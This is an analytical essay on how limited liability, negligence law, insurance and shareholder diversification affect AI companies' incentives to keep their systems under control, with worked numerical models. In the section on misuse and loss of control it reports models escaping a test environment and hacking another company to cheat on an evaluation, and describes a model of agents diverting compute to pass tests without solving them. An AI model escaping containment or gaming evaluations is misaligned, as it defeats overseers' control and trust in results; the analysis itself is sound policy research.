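# Limited liability, catastrophic risk and AI companies' incentives to keep their systems controllable

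## Limited liability and the cost of losing control of an AI system

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, whatever harm it causes. It has been the normal rule for corporations in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century, and it covers the owners of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A developer that lost control of a powerful system could do damage worth many times its own value. Its owners would lose their investment, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over how much this gap weakens a company's incentive to be careful. AI adds to this debate because governments may also come to depend on these systems, and limited liability would not protect an autocratic ruler, who may lose office, freedom or life if a system escapes control.

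### Why the law caps shareholders' losses

The best-known economic defence of limited liability is Easterbrook and Fischel's *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). In their example, someone who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100, just as someone who lends the firm $100 does. If shareholders instead had to cover whatever the company could not pay, they argue, one bankrupt firm could take an investor's whole wealth, so investors would hold shares in few firms and watch each of them closely. They would also have to watch one another, since the richest shareholders would end up paying for the rest. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so shares would have no single market price and takeovers would be harder. Managers would turn down risky projects with good average returns, such as new products, because their shareholders could no longer spread the risk.

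Others bear the losses that limited liability spares shareholders. Lenders, suppliers and employees can ask for better terms when they see a firm taking chances, so the firm pays them in advance for the risk. A stranger whom the firm injures made no such bargain. Easterbrook and Fischel accept this, but they think critics exaggerate the problem, since firms have their own reasons to insure. They add that abolishing limited liability would not solve it, because anyone whose assets fall short of their expected liabilities has the same temptation to take too much risk. Lawyers call such a person or firm judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages that a court could award.

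In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that limited liability leads companies to spend too little on precautions and investors to put too much money into hazardous industries, because a business can be worth owning even when it costs society more than it yields. They proposed that each shareholder pay a proportionate part of any damages the company leaves unpaid. They agreed that a shareholder can always escape this liability through personal bankruptcy, but held that putting any personal wealth at risk beyond the shares still improves the incentive. No large economy has adopted their proposal as a general rule.

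American law also lets owners decide how much they stand to lose. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) points out that no general law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance. A parent company can place a dangerous operation in a thinly funded subsidiary, take the profits out as dividends, and lose only what is left in the subsidiary if the danger materialises. LoPucki, who wants controlling owners to carry unlimited liability, lists AI among the technologies that will make this problem worse, and expects the companies involved to have almost nothing for victims to claim. That seems overstated for the largest AI companies, which hold very large assets, but any of them could move its dangerous operations into such a subsidiary.

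New technologies also create a timing problem. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic, 2018) describes a life cycle in which people inside an industry notice a danger first, while the public and regulators learn of it only after losses have mounted. Many tobacco company scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but the industry was still denying the proof in 1999. Until regulation or compulsory insurance arrives, limited liability in effect gives investors free insurance.

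### Negligence, externalities and tail risk

The cap matters only if a company owes damages. Tort law, under which people can claim compensation for wrongful injuries, determines whether it does. Under negligence, a defendant pays if the victim proves that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that such care would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution.

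Negligence is the only claim clearly available against AI developers under current American law, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil. Courts apply it narrowly, asking, for example, whether a driver was texting but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Under this approach, Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a developer that ran all the standard tests before releasing a model would probably owe nothing for a fraud committed with it, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Victims could therefore bear much of the harm even before limited liability applied.

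Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), externalities in AI are worse where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, since a company then has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

The most important externality here is tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers a case in which an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial. The participants suffer $10 million of harm in total, but the episode reveals that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, 200 times the visible harm. If the developer's shares are worth $100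 billion, the same 0.2 per cent chance of ruin costs its owners only $200 million in expectation, a tenth of what it costs society. Formal models refine this calculation, but the root of the problem is the gap between the owners' expected loss and society's.

### Misuse and loss of control

Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. A loss of control occurs when a system acts against those people's intentions and they cannot stop it in time. Some researchers reserve the term for graver cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which advanced systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The broader definition is more useful for studying incentives because it includes the small failures from which a company might learn. One such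 failure came to light in July 2026. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation.

Losing control of an AI system also differs from losing control of events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could lose the ability to steer their own affairs through disruption caused by AI, even if no AI system gains that ability instead. Of the two, losing control of an AI system is the one a developer can spend money to prevent.

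Misuse, unlike a loss of control, leaves the developer's main asset working. A model that helps a scammer write fraudulent messages, or makes fake intimate images of a real person, has done what its user asked, and the victims are outsiders. The developer may face lawsuits, bad publicity or new regulation, but it can go on selling access to the model.

Developers have a selfish reason to work on control, because an AI model that nobody can direct is a poor product. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) accordingly treats alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) as important for both commerce and safety. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has since built the idea into a model of the whole economy in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In it, an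 AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Every unit the agent diverts reduces the firm's income. Pinter finds that market prices limit diversion because the agent gives some weight to the firm's profit. As useful AI work grows scarce, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, so the wage falls. An extra unit of useful AI work then adds more to profit than before, even though total profit is lower.

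This discipline is incomplete. In Pinter's model, diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm at once. Each investor takes that probability as given because no single investor can change it much, so owners count the income they lose themselves but ignore what they add to the shared risk. Firms could make people better off by jointly moving a little money from computing capacity into checking on their agents, but no firm has enough reason to do so alone. Because the model economy is stylised and Pinter took the plausible sizes of its parameters from the answers of AI models, the results establish a mechanism but provide little evidence of its strength.

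A company's commercial incentive to prevent accidents also depends on whether the victims are its customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt third parties. Customers can take their business elsewhere, so the company can lose revenue after the first kind of accident even where courts do not hold it liable. If a coding agent brings down a client's systems, the client will complain and may leave. If a model copies itself out of a test laboratory and commits crimes against strangers, the victims have no business to withdraw. Both are losses of control, but the company has a much stronger commercial motive to prevent the first. That motive is incomplete even when the victims are customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a company that supplies a language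 model to competing businesses and finds that it may spend too little on safety because it does not collect the full value of safety improvements.

A controllable AI system can still be misused, and control can increase that danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off in current alignment techniques, in which a system that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. A developer or ruler may therefore have strong reasons to want an obedient system but little reason to care how its obedience affects outsiders.

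### Four sizes of disaster

How much this matters depends on the size of the event. The reference points here are $1 billion, $100 billion, $10 trillion, and human extinction. Trout's figures from 2025 provide a comparison. The largest property damage and liability insurance policies cover a few billion dollars, and no company's combined cover appears to exceed $20 billion. American insurers in these lines had a total surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and the largest technology companies had market values in the low trillions.

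A company could thus insure against a $1 billion event, although Trout warns that existing policies almost certainly exclude many of the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. At $100 billion, victims would depend mainly on the company's own resources. Losses of $10 trillion would be about nine times those insurers' entire surplus, and extinction would leave nobody to sue.

| Size of event | Shareholders | Founders | An autocratic ruler | The public |
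|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Most of the bill, if a court finds the company liable | A small part of their fortune | Usually little | Whatever harm the victims cannot prove in court |
| $100 billion | A large part of their shares' value, or all of it | Perhaps their company and most of their wealth | Depends on whether the event weakens the regime | Whatever the company and its insurers cannot pay |
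| $10 trillion | All their shares in the developer, and losses on other investments | Nearly everything they own | Possibly office, freedom or life | Almost all the damage |
| Extinction | Their lives | Their lives | Life | Everyone's lives |

Dollars are a poor measure of the losses in the ruler's column. A $1 billion failure inside the security services could end a regime, while a ruler might survive a far more expensive disaster that struck only the civilian economy. In the last row, limited liability cannot be what weakens the owner's incentive, because no legal rule shields an owner from extinction. But an owner who weighs only personal losses counts just their own death, or their family's, out of more than eight billion.

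### What owners can lose and what victims can collect

In a disaster, a company's owners can lose at most the market value of their shares through the company, and this cap matters for deterrence. A separate cap matters for compensation: victims can collect at most what the company's assets and insurance provide after creditors with prior claims are paid. The two amounts can differ widely.

A hypothetical developer has shares worth $300 billion and $40 billion of assets that a bankruptcy court could sell. It owes $20 billion to lenders who hold those assets as security, and it carries $5 billion of insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that in an American bankruptcy, injured outsiders are paid after secured lenders and share what remains with the ordinary creditors. If there are no ordinary creditors, the victims can collect $25 billion, made up of the $20 billion of remaining assets and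 the insurance. Those remaining assets accounted for only $20 billion of the shares' value. The other $280 billion came from expected future profits, which disappear with the business. A $100 billion disaster that destroyed the company would therefore cost its owners three times the harm and leave three-quarters of the victims' losses unpaid. If the harm were $10 trillion, the owners' loss would equal 3 per cent of it, and the victims would recover a quarter of 1 per cent.

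Arguments about AI liability go wrong when they assume that what a company can pay in damages equals what its owners stand to lose. A company with few saleable assets may be unable to compensate anyone, yet its owners may have a lot to lose. Trout found it plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many AI start-ups, but very implausible that it would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He concluded that other problems, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, distort the industry more than companies' inability to pay damages in full. But he chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, so his conclusion applies much less to events of $100 billion or more. Weil's argument is strongest for those larger events, because a company already bankrupted by damages loses nothing more by causing further harm.

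Both caps apply to companies, but people make the decisions. A founder with most of their fortune in one developer is in a different position from an index fund with a small stake in it, a salaried executive or a head of state. Keeping AI systems under control takes money, computing power and time, and the benefits go largely to people who have no say in the decision. Which decision-makers would personally lose enough from a loss of control to devote those resources to preventing it anyway?

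## Economic models of a developer whose losses are capped

Economists usually study this question with a model of accidents in which a company chooses how much to spend on safety, and more spending makes a disaster less likely. The owners weigh that spending against only their own possible losses, so they may spend less than would be best for society as a whole. The gap between the two amounts shows how far the cap on owners' losses weakens their incentive to prevent a disaster.

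### The judgment-proof model

The standard version comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x stand for the company's spending on safety, p(x) for the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, L for the harm a disaster would do, and S for the owners' maximum loss, which is the market value of their shares. Society does best when safety spending and expected harm add up to as little as possible:

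x + p(x) × L

The owners pay for the same safety spending but can lose no more than S, so they minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) × min(L, S)

Here min(L, S) is the smaller of L and S. If the harm is smaller than S, the two sums are identical and the owners choose the right amount of safety. If it is larger, they plan as though a disaster would do only S of damage. This simpler formula, for people who care only about average outcomes, appears in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Shavell's 1986 paper also covers people who dislike risk.

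Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1 trillion. It can spend $10 billion on a precaution, perhaps several months of extra testing, that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 1% of $10 trillion = $100 billion | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion |
| With the precaution | $10 billion + 0.5% of $10 trillion = $60 billion | $10 billion + 0.5% of $1 trillion = $15 billion |

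The $10 billion precaution reduces society's expected losses by $50 billion but the owners' by only $5 billion, so the owners decline it. They would buy it only if they had more than $2 trillion at stake, because half a per cent of $2 trillion is $10 billion. With their losses capped, they would buy the same protection if it cost less than $5 billion, but not if it cost between $5 billion and $50 billion, even though society would still benefit.

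Companies can also adjust safety spending gradually. If every $10 billion halved the remaining risk, society would want the company to spend about $28 billion, which would reduce the chance of disaster to about 0.14 per cent. Owners with $1 trillion at stake would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce their expected losses by only about 70 cents. They would begin to spend once their stake passed about $1.4 trillion, and with $3 trillion at stake they would spend about $11 billion. This matches the general result in Shavell's 1986 paper that, under strict liability, people with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets.

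The cap also affects whether a company takes on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because it has only $100 million to lose, even though the plant could cause billions of dollars of losses. The AI developer has the same incentive. Suppose it expects to earn $30 billion from releasing its new model, and nobody else benefits. The release would cost society $60 billion even with the precaution, so society would be better off if the model were not released. The owners release it anyway, without the precaution, because they expect to come out $20 billion ahead.

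The formula also implies that owners can have less reason to limit the damage from a loss of control than to prevent one. Suppose a $1 trillion company could build a system that quickly shuts down every copy of a model, reducing the harm from a disaster from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the system would reduce society's expected loss by $50 billion, but it would save the owners nothing, because either disaster would wipe them out. The owners thus have some reason to prevent a disaster of this size, but no financial reason to make it smaller unless they can bring the harm below $1 trillion.

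Economists have found one case in which a cap can make people spend too much on safety. If an accident would bankrupt someone, they would then lose any money they hadn't spent on precautions, so each dollar of precaution effectively costs them slightly less than a dollar. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) argued that this can never lead to overspending on precautions that only limit the size of the harm. For precautions that lower its probability, Shavell points out that the effect shrinks as accidents become rarer. In the example above, it saves the owners about $50 million on the $10 billion precaution, far too little to change their decision.

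So far the example has assumed strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it has a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would count the $10 billion precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes the owners' liability, while skipping it leaves them with a 1 per cent chance of losing what they have at stake. They would then break even with $1 trillion at stake, instead of the $2 trillion needed under strict liability. Shavell likewise finds that the judgment-proof problem reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability.

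For AI, however, that advantage disappears if a disaster would destroy the company's business whatever the court decided. It also depends on courts examining the precautions that matter, and Weil's account of negligence law suggests they often look only at narrower questions. A negligence rule also does not discourage companies from releasing dangerous systems, since a careful company pays nothing for harm that occurs despite its precautions.

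### Why shares reward risk

Finance theorists reached the same problem by asking what a share is worth. In *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974), Merton treated the shares of an indebted company as a call option on its assets. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders can similarly pay off the company's debts and keep what remains, or walk away and leave the company to its creditors. Their shares are worth the assets minus the debts, or nothing if the debts are larger. An option becomes more valuable when the outcome becomes less certain, because its holder keeps the gains and avoids the largest losses.

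Jensen and Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that once a company's owners have borrowed, they can gain by switching to a riskier project even if it is worse on average. Suppose a company has $100 billion of assets and $80 billion of debts, so its shares are worth $20 billion. Its owners can take a gamble that leaves the assets worth either $150 billion or $30 billion, with equal probability, which reduces their average value to $90 billion. The shares will then be worth either $70 billion or nothing, an average of $35 billion. On average, the owners gain $15 billion and the lenders lose $25 billion.

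Unlike lenders, the victims of an AI disaster cannot charge for this risk in advance. In the $10 trillion example, the owners would not have to pay $9 trillion of the victims' claims, which amounts to free insurance worth 1 per cent of that sum, or $90 billion. Buying the precaution would halve the value of this insurance, so $45 billion of the precaution's $50 billion benefit goes to other people.

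Limited liability gives a valuable company with little debt almost no reason to gamble with ordinary losses. If a court holds a $1 trillion developer liable for a $1 billion accident, its owners bear the whole cost. The incentive to gamble is strongest when the shares are already close to worthless. A start-up that is running out of money, or that expects a rival to take its customers, may gamble for survival, taking a large risk because its owners expect to lose everything otherwise. A company could therefore become reckless after it falls behind, even if it was cautious while it led the industry.

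### Models of AI

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI, though few of their models include an explicit cap on liability. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, because waiting provides information before more sectors commit.

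Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. The damage it could do grows with its capabilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the long-run gains. But private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. They may also adopt the technology for the wrong uses first. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

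Limited liability is one reason firms might bear only part of the damage, but the model does not separate it from other reasons. Firms in the model cannot spend money to make the technology safer, and the chance of disaster does not depend on how many sectors adopt it. The model therefore supports the claim that companies will deploy AI too fast, but it does not estimate how much they will neglect control.

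*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) focuses on the decision to release an AI system. A developer can sell the system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited group of users, which reveals something about its dangers. Harm to outsiders grows with the number of users. The developer does not fully count this harm and is more optimistic about it than the rest of society, so its choices about testing and release are not the best for society.

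The usual remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax fails here, because the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes about the risk and so cannot predict how it will respond. They propose that the regulator decide whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must test it on a few users first. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow a general release.

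Developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model so that it could learn about the risks before a wider release. That decision is evidence against the crudest prediction that a company with capped losses will release everything immediately. But it fits the formula, because owners with a great deal at stake will still take precautions that cost them little.

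An earlier version of the same paper, revised in January 2024, dealt directly with limited liability. In it, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When testing was cheap, however, combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even for developers with limited liability. This is probably because tests keep the most dangerous systems off the market, so liability only has to deal with harms that companies can afford to pay for. The combination would work much less well against a system that behaved safely during tests and dangerously afterwards.

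Tsoy's model adds the competing businesses that buy access to a language model. A travel agency, for example, might use the language model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These mistakes hurt the agency through fines or a damaged reputation, but they don't directly hurt the supplier. The supplier still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agency and the two bargain over the price.

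The supplier invests before this bargaining begins, and its customers keep part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. But competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers common, low-impact errors that become rarer as a company collects more safety data, and it assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. In a catastrophe, most victims would be strangers to the supplier, and no customer would pay it to protect them. Tsoy's results therefore give good reason to expect companies to work on everyday reliability, but they are little guide to companies' incentives to prevent a loss of control that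 causes $10 trillion in harm.

### The race for market share

Trout argues that the judgment-proof model misses the main forces acting on AI companies. It counts only a company's current assets, leaving out goals other than money and the future profits that its owners would lose in a bankruptcy. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the companies they run, OpenAI and xAI respectively, had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

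Trout puts much more weight on competition. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue and xAI at about 800 times. These valuations make sense only if investors expected the winners to dominate an enormous market. Several company leaders also say that developing human-level AI will decide humanity's future. To people with these beliefs, coming second could seem worse than a small risk of disaster.

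Trout expects companies in the race to spend heavily on stopping their models from making things up, because success would win customers. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no comparable advantage. He cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. The share asking for "much more" priority was higher when the examples of safety research left out common problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular, though the survey recorded researchers' opinions, not companies' spending.

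Safety research also benefits competitors, who can copy a better way of controlling AI systems without paying for the research behind it. Much of this research requires a large upfront investment, and each company earns less from its own discoveries when more companies share the market. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the work, and would have one even if every company could pay for all the harm it caused.

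Trout draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric (2017), in which a company can go bankrupt from low earnings or from an accident. If accidents are the greater threat, the company may take more care than is best for society, because its owners want to protect their future profits. If low earnings are the greater threat, the company takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second situation, since they lose money quickly and depend on investors who expect rapid growth.

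Part of this objection depends on how one measures the owners' stake. Shavell's papers use the assets that an injurer holds now, and Trout is right that this leaves out most of what a successful AI company is worth. The market value of its shares already includes expected future profits, which is why investors may value a company at many times its revenue. For the $300 billion developer in the earlier example, using the share price makes the owners' stake fifteen times as large as the assets that victims could claim, but still tiny compared with a $10 trillion disaster.

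Today's share price may understate what owners would lose in a disaster, because it averages over futures in which the company succeeds and futures in which it fails. A company able to cause a $10 trillion disaster would probably have succeeded already, and its shares could by then be worth several times as much. The price could also overstate what owners expect to lose, because a government might rescue a company it considers essential. Trout thinks the government is increasingly likely to see AI companies that way, although he notes that a disaster could lead to harsh regulation instead.

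The thought experiment about Altman and Musk is weaker than it looks, because the judgment-proof model also predicts that the two men would carry on much as before. For a company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, moving $80 billion into cash barely changes what its owners could lose. Even if it added $80 billion to what they could lose, the precaution in the earlier example would be worth only $400 million more to them.

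The race itself is a stronger objection, and it fits into the same formula. Suppose the $10 billion precaution delays a product, and the delay adds half a percentage point to the chance that a rival will destroy the company's business. The precaution now saves the owners an expected 0.5 per cent of S by making a disaster less likely, but costs them the same amount by making defeat by a rival more likely. These amounts cancel out however valuable the company is, so a higher share price would not persuade the owners to spend the $10 billion.

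Removing the cap would change the owners' decision in this case. If the owners of a $1 trillion company had to bear the full $10 trillion, the precaution would save them $50 billion in expected damages, and it would cost them $10 billion plus $5 billion in expected losses to rivals. But if the delay added five percentage points to the chance of ruin, those losses to rivals would rise to $50 billion, and the owners would decline the precaution even with unlimited liability. The cap is therefore likely to matter most for safety measures that cost money, while the race is likely to matter most for those that take time. Testing a model for several more months does both, so the cap and the race are both likely to affect that decision.

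Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in his article's recommendation of compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes. He states that the company did not fund the research. His interest does not obviously explain his doubts about the judgment-proof model, because that model provides the best-known argument for compulsory insurance. He also says that the conclusion surprised him and runs somewhat counter to his earlier work.

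### How the proposed remedies change the calculation

Economists have studied compulsory insurance more closely than any other remedy. Shavell's 2005 paper considers a rule that lets a company operate only if its assets and insurance together reach a required amount, z. If insurers can see how careful the company is, they charge less when it takes more care. A company with assets below z then minimises x + p(x) × z, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, as though it had z to lose. Setting z equal to the full harm would remove the incentive to take too little care for any company able to pay the premium.

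The result reverses if insurers cannot see how careful the company is. The premium then stays the same whatever the company does, and insurance makes the company less careful. Even if an accident would bankrupt the company with or without insurance, it has less to lose once it has paid the premium. Shavell gives the example of a person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium and has only $170,000 left to protect. An insurer might find it easy to check whether a developer has installed a particular safeguard, but hard to judge whether its researchers take warning signs seriously.

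The size of the insurance market is an even greater obstacle. If a developer worth $1 trillion bought $20 billion of cover, roughly the most that any company appears to hold, the $10 billion precaution would be worth $5.1 billion to the developer's owners instead of $5 billion. Trout's case for compulsory insurance therefore rests mainly on what insurers do besides charging premiums. They can set safety rules, refuse to cover reckless companies and pay for research. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together, because it could spread the cost of safety research among them and would have no stake in which of them won the race.

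In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay any damages the responsible company could not. The proposal is modeled on the funds that American states use to pay the customers of failed insurance companies. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators would estimate from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

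This makes each company also account for its share of the damage from other companies' disasters. Suppose there are five developers, each worth $1 trillion. If one of them caused $10 trillion of harm, all five would be ruined. The $10 billion precaution would then save each company's owners $5 billion in expected losses, or $25 billion in total. If each company contributed $2 billion to the cost, all five would gain. Friedman expects this shared exposure to lead developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems.

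The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is that the other companies would pay only after the responsible one had exhausted its own resources, so its owners would lose as much as they do today. This keeps their incentive to be careful from weakening but does not strengthen it, since they still lose no more than S from their own disaster. Any improvement has to come from pressure by the other companies or from the formula that sets each company's share. The measures Friedman suggests for that formula mostly track a company's size, so they would reward being small more than being careful.

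Pressure from other companies may also be slow to develop. Trout points out that American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of major accidents since 1975. But they would pay only after an accident, and they had no effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' own losses) after a near miss, a smaller accident such as the drug trial in his example, for the risk of catastrophe that the company took. The owners would then take into account the chance of a near miss multiplied by the size of the award. In the $10 trillion example, the uncovered part of the expected harm is $90 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10 per cent, the award must be $900 billion to make the owners count all of that harm. A precaution that halved the chance of both the near miss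 and the catastrophe would then be worth the full $50 billion to them.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. With these figures, if a near miss had only a 5 per cent chance, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the company is worth, and the cap would apply again. Near misses must also come from the same weaknesses as disasters, since a company could otherwise avoid the awards by preventing small accidents and leaving the large danger in place. A company could also gain by concealing near misses.

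The main objection to Weil's proposal is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. The award would be proportional to that estimate, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times the compensation, and in Weil's example they would be 200 times. American courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness as well, a condition Weil would drop.

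The government already ends up paying for many disasters that private insurers will not cover. Trout has proposed that it accept this role openly and charge AI developers a fee based on the risk, before any disaster happens. The ideal fee would equal the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm that the owners would not bear, or p(x) × (L − S). In the example, the fee would be $90 billion without the precaution and $45 billion with it. Spending $10 billion on the precaution would then save the owners $45 billion in fees and $5 billion in expected losses, so they would buy it. If the model would still earn only $30 billion, they would not release it.

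Unlike damages, such a fee could also cover the risk of human extinction, because the company pays it before any disaster happens. Trout describes it as effectively a Pigouvian tax and suggests spending the money on safety. Its weakness is that the government would have to know the probability of a disaster and how much each precaution reduced it, which Trout notes is difficult for governments. American programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge roughly flat rates. A flat fee could discourage a company from releasing a dangerous system, but it would not reward the company for making the system safer. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer testing and approval to taxes partly because a regulator can require a test without knowing what the developer believes about the risk.

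Unlike these payments, criminal penalties can reach people who have no more money to lose. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison might deter someone who would not be deterred by losing their assets, but he warns that such penalties are costly for society to impose. In the formula, the threat of prison adds a personal loss to S for the executives who make the decision, even if their shareholders lose no more than before. For AI, a prosecutor would usually have to prove what an executive knew about a system that its own developers may not have fully understood.

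## Whether diversified shareholders want more caution or less

Many investors in large companies also own shares in hundreds of others, often through index funds, which hold shares in every company in a market in proportion to the company's value. The models in the previous section leave this out by assuming that a company's owners own nothing else. Diversification could make investors want an AI company to take more risk than its founder would, or less, depending on how far the damage from a failure would spread.

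### Two arguments about diversification

A diversified shareholder holds small stakes in many companies, so the failure of one matters little. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can take a gamble that will leave it worth either $250 billion or nothing, with equal probability. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company may well refuse, because there is a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. An investor with stakes in hundreds of companies that face similar but independent gambles wants them all to accept, because the investor can then expect a return close to 25 per cent overall.

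American corporate law also gives directors room to take risks. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Armour and Gordon (2013), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, accept that this protection makes sense for ordinary companies, but not for a bank whose collapse would bring down others, because its failure would cause losses throughout a diversified portfolio. Managers who weigh only the bank's own losses take more risk than its diversified shareholders want. Armour and Gordon propose making the directors and officers of such banks liable for excessive risks.

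Their earlier lecture, *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (2012), set out when a higher share price is also good for society. Share prices have to predict a company's earnings well, investors have to be able to spread the risks of its projects, and the law has to make the company bear the social costs of what it does. A large enough AI disaster would violate the last two conditions, because nobody can diversify away a loss that hits every company at once, and the developer could not pay for it.

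Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, applied similar reasoning to pollution. An investor whose holdings are broad enough to track the whole economy, called a universal owner, also owns the businesses that one company's pollution harms, and so has a financial reason to want less of it. Condon uses this to explain why large investors pressed fossil fuel producers to cut their emissions. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, starts from the finance theory that investors care about risk as well as average returns. Diversification removes the risks specific to one company but not those that affect the whole market, so Gordon argues that index funds serve their investors by backing shareholder proposals that reduce market-wide risk.

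These two arguments are compatible because they concern different failures. A diversified shareholder probably owns part of the rival that takes a developer's customers, but if the developer loses control of a powerful system, the damage may reach everything else in the portfolio. Such a shareholder should want AI companies to take risks on products that might fail commercially, but to be careful with systems that might cause a catastrophe.

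### An example with the whole market

Suppose an AI company worth $2 trillion can release its next model several months early. Doing so would add $200 billion to its value. It would also create a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cut the $100 trillion value of all shares by 30 per cent.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of this company alone | $200 billion | 1% of $2 trillion = $20 billion | Accept |
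| Owner of the whole market | $200 billion | 1% of $30 trillion = $300 billion | Refuse |

An investor who owns only this company would accept up to about a 10 per cent chance of disaster, while the universal owner would accept no more than about 0.7 per cent.

The universal owner also has less to gain from a race. If the $200 billion came entirely from customers taken from rivals, the rivals' shares would fall by about as much as the company's rose, and the universal owner would gain nothing. Universal owners who could control every AI company would therefore have a strong reason to stop the part of the race that only moves profits from one developer to another.

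A universal owner would also be more willing to pay for the $10 billion precaution that the owners of a $1 trillion developer declined in the previous section. The precaution would be worth the money to a universal owner if the disaster reduced the value of other companies by more than $1 trillion, a tenth of the total harm.

But the universal owner's refusal in the example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the faster release doesn't benefit other companies' shareholders. If having the model sooner also made other businesses more productive, and raised their combined value by just over 0.1 per cent, the universal owner would accept the gamble too. The second is that the company is a small part of the market. Alphabet was worth roughly $4.4 trillion in June 2026, and a 10 per cent gain for a company that size would be $440 billion, more than the expected loss of $300 billion. As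 AI companies come to make up more of the stock market, index investors have more to gain from faster releases.

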